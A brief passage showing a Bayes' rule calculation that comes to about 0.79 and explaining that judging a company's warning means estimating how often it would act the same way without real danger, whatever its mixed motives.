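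(0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30) / (0.90 × 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.10 × 0.70) ≈ 0.79

A company can believe its own warning and also enjoy the publicity, so she doesn't have to decide which motive was the real one. She needs to estimate how often the company would have acted the same way if there had been no danger.
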